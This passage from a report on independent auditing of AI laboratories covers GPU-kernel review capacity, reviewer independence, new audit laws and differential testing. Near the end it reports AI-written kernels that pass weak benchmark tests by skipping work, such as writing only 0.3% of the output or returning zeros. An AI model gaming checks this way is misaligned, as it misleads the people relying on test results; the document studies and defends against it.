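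The other example is *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's library for matrix multiplication. The engineers noticed that a CUTLASS kernel ran faster after a compiler update. They compared the two versions of the machine code and found that the new compiler had flipped one bit in a series of addition instructions. They concluded from unofficial assemblers that this bit lets a warp yield to other warps, although they called their explanation of why this helps "just a guess". They then wrote a script to change the same bit, and a related one, in their own compiled kernels, and some ran more than 10% faster. A reviewer who read only the kernel's source would not have seen this change.

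DeepSeek dropped the script in July 2025 because, according to later *DeepGEMM* notes, a newer compiler makes the change automatically. Others still edit compiled kernels. *CuAsmRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reorder machine instructions, for example by moving a copy ahead of a load. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F₂ Linear Algebra* (2026) presents a tool that AI agents could use for this kind of work, and warns that hand-written encoding rules can silently produce the wrong instructions.

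### How well people review ordinary code

Experiments on code review mostly use ordinary programs, so they are at best a rough guide to reviewing kernels. In one of the more careful experiments, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The developers averaged 11 years of programming experience, and all but one were working professionals. The researchers chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and planted 48 issues in them.

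The reviews took over 50 hours in total. If the researchers spread the reviews evenly over the programs, the developers reviewed at most about 360 lines an hour. That figure includes reviews that started from a ready-made list of comments, but the lists didn't save time.

Developers who worked without a list varied a lot in which parts of the code they commented on, so what a review covers depends partly on who does it. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability. Only 22% of the Java issues and 36% of the Python issues were functional defects, which include missing waits.

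Evidence on how many defects reviewers find is older or less direct. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites early work on an IBM system in which formal inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. These figures favor inspection, but they don't include defects that both methods missed. The paper also cites Porter and colleagues, who concluded that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. If that holds for kernels, adding general programmers won't make up for a shortage of specialists.

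Everyday review is lighter than those inspections and seems to catch less. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft don't find deep logic errors and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. It is a position paper in favour of replacing human review with AI agents, so its choice of studies may be biased towards discouraging results.

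Mozilla's records, though, also show that faults often survive review, even in a well-run project with code that far more people can read than can read GPU kernels. *RippleGUItester* (2026) examined 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser that had been through review and automated tests, and found that 11,910 of them (12.2%) introduced new bugs. The true share is probably higher because some bugs are never discovered. The reviewers' detection rate can't be calculated from these records, which don't include how many faults they stopped.

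None of this research measured how many missing waits a specialist finds in a kernel. A review team could measure this by deliberately removing some waits and checking how many of the gaps its specialists find. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) divided the number of true defects found by the number planted, and also counted false alarms. The same exercise with kernels would take a few days of specialists' time and give the team a detection rate to report with its conclusion.

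The score would also show how much a second reader adds. If each reader finds half the faults and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.5² = 75%. But a second reading won't catch the fault in FlashInfer if neither reader knows that a shuffle doesn't order memory accesses.

### How much five reviewers can read

The inputs to this illustrative calculation do not come from a real laboratory. Suppose the code behind a claim is 200,000 lines long and two people read every line. Each reads 150 lines an hour, less than half the pace in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, because a kernel is harder to follow than a to-do list program. Each of the five reviewers can do 20 hours of close reading a week.

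- First reading: 200,000 × 2 ÷ 150 ≈ 2,667 hours
- Time available: 5 × 20 = 100 hours a week
- Duration: 2,667 ÷ 100 ≈ 27 weeks

Half a year might be acceptable if the code didn't change in that time. But if engineers change 5% of the lines every week, keeping the approvals up to date would mean reading 10,000 lines twice, which takes 133 hours a week. The reviewers have only 100 hours, so they would never catch up.

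How far they get depends on where the changes fall. In a week, five reviewers can read 7,500 lines twice, or 3.75% of the code. If the changes fall evenly, they also undo 5% of the approvals that already exist. Writing *A* for the share of the code with a current approval:

*A* next week = 0.95 × *A* this week + 0.0375

*A* is about 56% after 27 weeks and levels off at 75%. Seven reviewers could reach full coverage, but only after about 60 weeks. In practice, engineers tend to rework the same files repeatedly, so the reviewers might cover all the stable code and still fall behind on the newest code, where new mistakes are most likely.

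A review can change the sum in several ways. The first-reading times in the table ignore any changes made in the meantime.

| Plan | First reading | Hours a week to keep up | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every line | 27 weeks | 133 | Nothing, but five reviewers can't sustain it |
| One reader for every line | 13 weeks | 67 | The faults a second reader would have found |
| Two readers for the riskiest fifth | 5 weeks | 27 | Any reading of the other four fifths |
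| Half as much code | 13 weeks | 67 | Support for some chips, formats or features |
| A new frozen version every 13 weeks | 27 weeks | About 100 | Recent improvements and fixes |

Sampling by risk saves the most time, but it depends on an accurate ranking. The workaround that hid Anthropic's compiler bug, for instance, would probably have ranked low. Reading only the riskiest fifth leaves the five reviewers with 73 spare hours a week. They could use some of that time to read random lines from the rest of the code. If serious faults are as common there as in the riskiest fifth, the ranking isn't working.

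Cutting the amount of code can work surprisingly well. The first version of DeepGEMM had one core kernel of about 300 lines. At the assumed pace, two people could each read it in two hours, but code that dense would surely take longer, and they would also have to check whatever it takes from CUTLASS. DeepGEMM's developers reported that it matched or beat expert-tuned libraries for various matrix sizes but did poorly on some. The main tradeoff was narrower coverage, as it supported only Hopper GPUs, one low-precision number format and one memory layout. By April 2026, the library had grown to support a second GPU generation and more number formats, and it included a single kernel that combines several stages of a model's computation with communication between GPUs.

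Simpler synchronisation would also make each line quicker to read, and it may slow the code only slightly. When Wu and colleagues removed redundant synchronisation from 83 kernels, the median run time fell by only 1%, although the largest reduction was 15%. These kernels were already heavily optimised, so the result doesn't mean that a kernel in the older, simpler style would be nearly as fast.

Freezing the code helps because a line that changes four times between versions has to be reviewed again only once. If 5% of lines change each week, spread evenly across the code, about 49% of the lines differ after 13 weeks. Reading each of those lines twice takes just under 1,300 hours, and the five reviewers have 1,300. Each version would go into service 13 weeks after its freeze and stay in service until 26 weeks after the freeze.

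That is a long time for a company competing on speed. The early notes on DeepGEMM list a top speed of 1,358 trillion operations a second for ordinary dense multiplications, and by 18 April 2025 the developers reported up to 1,550, though perhaps for different matrix sizes. In July they restructured the whole library, which would have voided most approvals of the earlier version. Freezing a version also means keeping its faults. PyTorch 2.8.0 had a data race in one of its training functions, which version 2.9.0 fixed. A company that froze 2.8.0 would have kept the race unless its own reviewers found it.

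## Finding reviewers who are qualified and independent

The calculation above assumed that five people who can judge a GPU kernel are available. They must also have no stake in the company, which is a difficult requirement because many engineers who can read fast kernels work for the companies that outsiders want to check.

### How scarce the specialists are

Anthropic's hiring offers some evidence on finding qualified specialists. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance engineering team, describes how the company recruits engineers who make its models run quickly on AI chips. In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and spending far more on chips than before, but it had too few performance engineers. Hume's post on Twitter brought in more promising candidates than the interviewers could handle, so he spent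 two weeks designing a take-home test. More than 1,000 people have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, that is roughly 2% to 10% of the candidates. These percentages don't measure how many candidates could review a kernel, because Anthropic had a limited number of jobs and wanted people who could write exceptionally fast code. A candidate who narrowly missed might still be able to notice a missing wait. The figures also leave out specialists who never applied, including those already at other laboratories, so we can't infer from them how many specialists there are.

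Hume's experience hiring performance engineers suggests that the supply of qualified reviewers can grow. Hume kept deep learning out of the hiring test because most performance engineers hadn't worked on it and could learn the specifics on the job. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. One early hire started optimising kernels immediately and found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. An audit firm could recruit the same kind of person, but it would have to provide recent chips and experienced colleagues to learn from, and then keep the laboratories from hiring them away.

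The number of people needed may not be large. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If each of the six wanted five to seven specialist reviewers, as in the earlier calculation, they would need 30 to 42 people in total, and Anthropic may have hired that many through a single test. This estimate assumes 200,000 lines of code, and a real laboratory could easily have more. Still, who employs the specialists may matter as much as how many exist.

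### What a test of writing code leaves out

Hume's test uses a simulated chip with several cores, a scratchpad memory that the programmer must manage by hand, and instructions that can do several things at once. Candidates receive a slow program and make it faster. The score is the number of clock cycles the final program takes. Candidates may use AI tools, as they would on the job.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume wrote a new version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result by the end of two hours. The person who achieved that result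 had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

People still did better when they had unlimited time. Opus 4.5 got down to 1,487 cycles after 11.5 hours, and later to 1,363 with improved tooling, but the fastest human solution was substantially faster. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so people may no longer be ahead.

The test doesn't measure reviewing, though. A candidate who makes a program faster can see the cycle count fall, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the kernel is correct or the fault is well hidden. Reviewers also have no target, because nobody can tell them how many faults are left to find. A target helped Opus 4.5 on the test. The model stopped early because it thought the chip's memory speed set a limit it couldn't beat, and it found the trick only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable.

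As the models improved, the test also moved further from reviewing. The original opened with a bug that candidates had to fix, and the second version put less weight on debugging. But Hume writes that his engineers' work now includes hard debugging and figuring out how to verify that systems are correct, and that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

An audit firm could instead turn the planted-fault exercise into a hiring test, with some clean kernels mixed in so that a candidate who objected to everything wouldn't get full marks. A short test won't be very precise. If a candidate's true detection rate is 50%, a test with 20 independent faults will give a result between about 28% and 72% roughly 95% of the time. With 100 faults, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

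The faults would also have to be unfamiliar. Hume tried a replacement problem based on one of his own trickier optimisations, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved it. He thinks this was the wrong choice because engineers on many platforms had struggled with similar problems, so the model had plenty of material to draw on. A test built from well-known kernel bugs would have the same weakness.

### Experts with a stake in the companies

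Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts of interest. Leaving a company doesn't necessarily remove the conflict, because many of these companies are privately owned and former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Shares in a rival company could also create a conflict, since their owner might gain from a harsh review.

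The paper proposes stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. The lead should hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and everyone else should disclose what they hold. This makes sense when the lead can judge the others' work. On a kernel review, however, the lead may be an expert in testing models who has to take the specialist's word that the synchronisation is right. If that specialist owns shares, readers will know about them but not whether they affected the conclusion. A specialist with no stake could reread a sample of the code, though this would take up more of the specialists' scarce time.

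Recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a very narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor might then become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. They reply that this could happen under any rules, and suggest that the lead sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Having to sign gives the lead a reason to ask harder questions, but not the ability to read PTX. The former employee may also have to review code they wrote or approved, and could easily overlook the same fault again.

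Cooling-off periods stop people from moving directly between a company and its auditor, in either direction. Kernel specialists' knowledge goes out of date during the break, so someone who spends a year away may return knowing an older chip than the one in use. The paper accepts that a long period might be too restrictive when there are so few experts, and in that case it recommends using the narrow subcontractor instead.

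The paper also recommends an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialties. A separate body would oversee the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done for American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. An endorsement in GPU code would save clients from judging reviewers themselves. But the specialists who could write and mark the exam are the same ones needed for the reviews. They would also have to keep rewriting the exam if it stopped being useful as quickly as Hume's test did.

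Universities are another source of reviewers, and Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to be able to work with research institutions. Students can do serious work in this area, as Lidbury did on GPU compilers. He needed only the compilers, but nobody can examine a laboratory's private kernels without an invitation. Laboratories also compete for the same students, as Anthropic's hiring shows.

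Many of these safeguards come from financial auditing, where a firm is also supposed to avoid depending on a single client for more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. The paper suggests AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier AI companies. Financial auditing has plenty of accountants, so a client can hire another firm if a conflict of interest disqualifies the first. But if only two or three outsiders know a particular chip well, disqualifying one of them could end the review.

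Several contributors to the paper work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which could gain if companies commission more audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends. But its footnotes openly describe the weak points of its remedies.

### What the new laws require of auditors

Demand for auditors is about to rise. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). It is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California enacted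 two related laws in September, but neither requires developers to commission an audit.

| Law | Status | Compulsory audit? | Technical qualification | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | Not named in the audit provisions |
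| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Not named |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted on 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | No | A team with the skills for the audit, including any specialised expertise it needs | Not named |

The Illinois qualification is weaker than it looks. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, the Act doesn't require those people to work on the audit in question. The report must list everyone who did, so the state or a reader can at least look up their backgrounds if the developer doesn't redact the names. The required expertise is also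 in model safety, and someone who has it may never have read a GPU kernel.

Whether the auditor sees any code depends on what the audit is for. The auditor checks that the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for this, though it can make auditors read them on its premises and restrict their notes. A developer can therefore limit what an auditor may ask for by promising less in its framework. If the framework promises a filter, an auditor could argue that checking whether it runs requires the source code. The auditor would find it harder to demand kernels if the framework never promises that the model on sale computes the same thing as the one that passed the tests.

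California's SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for which auditors can apply. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the bill the first framework of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) leaves a state agency to decide what counts as sufficient expertise. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is sensible because they have the relevant knowledge, but it means the companies' own employees will advise on who is fit to check them.

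AB 1405 comes closest to requiring the right skills. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a team that couldn't read kernels would presumably break the law by auditing them. The law also excludes anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with a material part in the subject of the audit. An engineer who left a laboratory's kernel team in the spring couldn't review the laboratory's kernels that autumn, but could review its reward code if they'd had no part in writing it.

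The rule on auditors joining the companies they audit became weaker as AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so a reviewer could sign a favourable report and join the company a month later. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting all these rules on independence and skill. Those standards require professional competence, but AB 1405 doesn't separately hold accountants to its own requirement for specialised expertise.

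Business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because of the lack of standards. At a committee hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The Chamber's members have an interest in avoiding regulation, but she has a point about kernel review. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones are available, but provides none for reading GPU code.

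People also disagree about whether there are enough auditors for the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins expects the law's rules on competence and independence to shrink the pool considerably in the short term, because financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no audit experience. Didech, an Illinois legislator, said in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work. He may well be right about checking that a company followed its own procedures, but experience of compliance audits is no evidence that a firm can judge optimised GPU code.

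### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The laboratories have also started to host evaluators voluntarily. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the most generous arrangement so far. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

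The exception for architecture could matter a lot for kernels. Engineers write a fast kernel for particular operations and matrix sizes, so a precise description of a fault might reveal part of the model's design. METR might then have to publish the conclusion without the detail that would let another specialist check it.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. In the lowest, groups such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators said that anyone embedded in a laboratory should have no other major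 business dealings with it. A firm of Accenture's size can presumably recruit specialists more easily than a small non-profit, but its review would be less convincing to anyone who doubts its independence.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but thezvi argues that the November agreements fall short of this. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

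Four months is also short for a review of low-level code. Even if all six people were kernel specialists with no other work, and each did 20 hours of close reading a week for 17 weeks, they would read for a total of 2,040 hours. Reading the 200,000 lines in the earlier example twice would take about 2,667 hours.

### Whether skill is really what limits audits

Access and incentives arguably hold audits back more than any shortage of skill. An ordinary engineer with access to the logs could have found the larger grading errors. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators.

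Money is also part of the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay the evaluators and what business model could support them. Most of these groups are non-profits that compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world. Specialists may therefore seem scarce partly because auditing offers too few well-paid, lasting jobs.

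Outside reviewers also depend on help from a company's staff. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could be especially harmful to a review of kernels. DeepSeek's engineers could only guess why one of their own tricks worked, and a reviewer who can't talk to the engineer who wrote such code may not learn that the explanation is a guess.

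A lack of methods limits some reviews even when reviewers have the access and skills they need, such as the ability to read PTX. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

This evidence is better than the evidence for a shortage of skill, which rests on one company's hiring, a law firm's forecast and the judgment of experts who work in auditing. But most of the better evidence concerns tests of how models behave or reviews of how companies trained them. None of the assignments described above involves checking kernels, so those evaluators' experience can't show whether they have the skill to do it.

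Open-source kernels are a better test, because anyone can read them without permission. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in public repositories, and Wu and colleagues found faulty synchronisation in CUTLASS and FlashInfer, both written by specialists. Access alone wasn't enough to remove those faults. This doesn't prove that too few people had the skill, since perhaps nobody was paid to look. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by paying outside specialists to review a few widely used public kernels and recording how many qualified people applied, what they charged and how many planted faults they found.

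## Testing a kernel against a reference implementation

An engineer who can't read a GPU kernel can still run it and compare its output with that of a simpler program for the same function. Engineers call this differential testing, and Vu and Tan note that nearly all GPU kernels ship with tests of this kind. It takes no knowledge of warps or barriers:

1. Choose a reference implementation, usually PyTorch's own version of the operation.
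2. Generate input tensors (arrays of numbers), usually at random.
3. Run the kernel and the reference on the same inputs.
4. Compare the outputs number by number, and accept the kernel if every number satisfies the rule below.

|output − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

The relative tolerance allows for rounding errors, which grow with the size of the number. The absolute tolerance matters when the reference value is close to zero, where the relative tolerance alone would allow almost no error.

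The reference doesn't need to be fast, so it can be more precise than the kernel. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) calculates each reference in 64-bit numbers on a CPU and rounds only the final answer to the kernel's format. The kernel and the reference also need to use the same random weights. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that three correct kernels once appeared to be wrong by 140% because their weights differed from the reference's.

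### Setting the tolerances

Many testers start from the defaults in PyTorch's testing function. For BF16, these are a relative tolerance of 1.6% and an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, so a kernel passes if it returns anything from about 1.968 to 2.032 when the reference value is 2. For 32-bit numbers, the relative tolerance is 0.00013%.

Nobody seems to have published a derivation of these figures. The blogger drisspg (2025) tried to reconstruct them and calculated that rounding a number once to BF16 changes it by at most 0.39%. PyTorch allows about four times that error in BF16, and about 22 times the largest single rounding error in the 32-bit format. Some margin makes sense because a kernel rounds many times, but drisspg found no better explanation for the exact values than intuition.

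If the tolerance is too loose, faulty kernels pass, and if it is too tight, correct kernels occasionally fail and developers eventually disable the test. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured this tradeoff by replacing hand-picked absolute tolerances with calibrated ones. To calibrate a tolerance, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and multiplied the 95th percentile of those errors by 1.5.

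For one attention kernel in a 16-bit format, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023. Across seven kernels with planted bugs, the share of runs that failed the test rose from 73% to 82%. False alarms also rose, from none to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. At that rate, a suite of 500 tests would produce about five false alarms each time an engineer ran it. The rate could be higher in practice, because Sarkar counted false alarms on the same runs that set the tolerances, all on one model of GPU.

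### Choosing the inputs

In a test, the size of the input can matter more than the numbers in it. Softmax, for example, turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each input and divides each result by their total. A kernel typically handles a row in blocks of fixed width, and if the row doesn't fill a block, the kernel has to fill the spare places. The filler should be minus infinity, because *e* to that power is 0. If the programmer uses 0 instead, each spare place adds 1 to the total. With three inputs of 0 and a block of four, the kernel then returns 1/4 for each input instead of 1/3.

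A tester who tries only rows of 128, 256 or 512 numbers may never see this kind of bug, because those rows fill the blocks exactly. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, planted it in two softmax kernels. Tests at those three sizes missed it in every run, while tests at sizes 1, 3 and 7 found it in every run of one kernel and 62% of runs of the other. Across all ten faulty kernels in the experiment, tests detected the fault in 78% of runs with the small odd sizes and 64% with the regular sizes, with no false alarms in either case. The small sizes did worse than a mixture of the two on a faulty attention kernel, so a sensible test includes both.

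Tests with extreme values caught 99% of the faulty runs but also failed 94% of the correct ones. The inputs included infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), and the checker rejected any output that contained NaN, even when the reference gave NaN for the same input. A fairer rule would accept NaN wherever the reference also returns it, though Sarkar had not yet tried this. The experiment was small, with eight runs per kernel and bugs that Sarkar chose, so the percentages are better evidence about which inputs to include than about how many real bugs a test will find.

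### Four kinds of bug that testing misses

Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in public kernels. An independent reference and the right settings would have exposed 40 of them, but the existing tests didn't cover the relevant path, shared the kernel's faulty logic or left out a comparison. Another 30 bugs fall into four groups that are harder to test for.

Seven of the bugs show up only for rare input values. For example, Hardshrink replaces small numbers with zero and leaves larger ones alone. With the usual threshold of 0.5, an input of exactly 0.5 should become 0, but the version in the attorch library returns 0.5. Every other input except −0.5 gives the right answer. A random number from a standard bell curve, rounded to 32 bits, equals 0.5 or −0.5 only about once in 32 million draws. In BF16, which has far fewer possible values, this happens about once in 500. A tester could therefore find this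 bug by switching to a coarser format or by including the threshold among the test inputs.

Other faults show up only with a combination of input values that no one would think to add to the tests by hand. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for an exercise in KernelBench, a public benchmark of how well AI models write GPU kernels. The kernel should add up a column of numbers and apply a function called GELU to the total, but a mistake in a loop makes it add only half the column. With the benchmark's random inputs, the half total and the full total are both strongly negative. GELU returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so the two answers are nearly the same. In a simulation covering 400,000 output positions, they differed by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the benchmark's tolerance.

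Eleven bugs depend on something that the tests leave unchanged, such as what was in memory before the kernel started. In one kernel from the Triton-distributed library, each block of threads adds its partial sum to a memory cell that the program has reserved but never set to zero. If the cell already holds *c*, the kernel returns the correct sum plus *c*, but during testing *c* often happens to be zero. A tester can look for this kind of bug by filling the memory with a large, recognisable number before each run.

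Six bugs cause a kernel to write outside the output that the test compares. In flash-linear-attention, a library of attention kernels, one kernel works on 4,096 elements at a time and doesn't check where the data ends. Given an output tensor with room for 64 numbers, it writes those 64 correctly and then another 4,032 beyond the end. The test passes because it compares only the first 64. The extra writes may corrupt another tensor and cause a wrong answer elsewhere in the program.

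The remaining six produce errors smaller than the tolerance. One of these is worth working through because its size depends heavily on the data.

### A variance that is slightly too large

InstanceNorm rescales the numbers in each channel of a model's data so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant ε to the variance. The kernel in a library called FlagGems stores the result in this form:

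*r* = 1 / √(variance + ε)

The layer also keeps a running average of the variance, which it can use after training. To update that average, the kernel recovers the variance from *r*. Since 1/*r*² = variance + ε, the kernel should subtract ε from 1/*r*², but it adds ε and gets variance + 2ε.

The error goes into the running variance but should not affect the layer's normalised output for the current batch, because *r* itself is correct. The table uses ε = 0.00001 and assumes that the running variance has settled at the wrong value. After training, the layer then divides by √(variance + 3ε) instead of √(variance + ε), so its outputs are too small.

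| True variance | Recovered variance | Error in the variance | Later outputs too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.01002 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 200% | 29% |

For most data the error is harmless, but a channel whose values barely vary could come out badly wrong.

A test on data with a tiny variance might not expose the bug. If the running variance starts at 1 and each update gives the new batch a weight of 0.1 (PyTorch's defaults), one update puts the running variance off by 0.1 × 2ε = 0.000002, whatever the true variance is. PyTorch's default tolerances for 32-bit numbers allow an error of about 0.000011, so the kernel passes.

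Vu and Tan say that differential testing can't detect this bug because the error on typical inputs is smaller than the tolerance that correct kernels need. This claim seems slightly too strong, because after ten consecutive updates on data with variance 1, the error reaches about 0.000013, which is over PyTorch's default tolerance. But a tester would have to think of running ten updates, and many projects use looser tolerances. Vu and Tan also warn that the error can compound over millions of training steps, but in a running average it levels off at 2ε.

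### Checking memory and timing while the kernel runs

Some of these faults are easier to find by watching what a kernel does to memory. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* is a free set of four tools for this, and an engineer can run it on an ordinary compiled program without special build settings:

- memcheck reports reads and writes outside the memory that a program has reserved;
- racecheck reports unordered accesses to shared memory;
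- initcheck reports reads of memory that nothing has written to, by default only in the GPU's main memory;
- synccheck reports invalid uses of barriers and similar instructions.

Memcheck could catch the 4,032 extra writes only if they fall outside allocated memory. If another tensor sits directly after the output, the writes land in memory the program is allowed to use. NVIDIA therefore provides an option that puts a gap after each allocation, so Memcheck is more likely to report a stray write. This helps less with a program that reserves one large area and divides it among its own tensors, as PyTorch commonly does.

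Biberstein and colleagues ran these tools on 600 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's test and that their own checker had found to be faulty. The tools gave an error or warning for 295 of them. The results varied greatly between types of fault:

| Fault | Kernels | Reported by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Race between warps over shared memory | 131 | 131 |
| Access out of bounds because of a wrong shape or layout | 56 | 56 |
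| Access out of bounds by one position at an edge | 11 | 1 |
| Read of uninitialised shared memory | 14 | 1 |
| Operation dropped, added or moved | 135 | 0 |
| All types, including others | 600 | 295 |

The tools are not designed to detect the last of the specific faults, since a kernel can use memory correctly and still calculate the wrong function. The table cannot show how many faults both methods missed. It also contains many near-copies, and the 135 kernels with a wrong operation come from only three exercises.

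Finding the 131 races is encouraging because all those kernels had given acceptable answers in the benchmark. Racecheck can therefore find an unordered access even when the timing happens not to cause a wrong answer. However, the tools reported none of the four races that Vu and Tan found in production kernels, though Vu and Tan limit this result to the runs they tried.

A run-time tool examines only the instructions that execute. If every test uses a length that is a multiple of 4,096, the flash-linear-attention kernel never writes past the end, so memcheck reports no error. Hardware can also hide faults. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely used GPU programming tutorial whose code relied on threads in a warp staying in step. NVIDIA stopped guaranteeing this after version 9.0 of its CUDA tools, so code that had worked for years could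 fail on a newer system.

### AI-written kernels that pass a weak test

A program that keeps the fastest AI-written kernel tends to select kernels that skip work without failing the test. Agarwal and colleagues found two examples among their own results on KernelBench. The exercise was a softmax on rows of 393,216 numbers. Because each row of the answer adds up to 1, the average correct value is about 0.0000025. The benchmark's absolute tolerance for BF16 was 0.01, roughly 4,000 times larger, so a kernel could pass by returning all zeros. A kernel that returned all zeros could also pass three other exercises out of the 60 they examined.

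One AI-written kernel applied softmax separately to each stretch of 1,024 numbers instead of to the whole row. Each row therefore summed to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were small enough to pass the comparison with the reference. The kernel appeared to run 1.7 times as fast as the best standard version, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283 times. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. The benchmark checks for cheating by searching for calls to library functions, and neither kernel made any.

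Their repaired test rejects a kernel if its overall error exceeds 2% of the overall size of the reference output. It also limits the largest single error to 5% of the largest reference value, checks how much of the output the kernel has filled in, and tests known properties of the operation, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. The 2% limit alone would reject both kernels, but it would not catch an error as small as the one in InstanceNorm.

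Agarwal and colleagues then nearly repeated the mistake in the first draft of their own benchmark, where the largest correct output in one exercise was 0.0125, barely above the old tolerance. They made ten measurement errors over the project, two of which hid real results. They found four of the ten by running a kernel they already knew was correct through the whole process.

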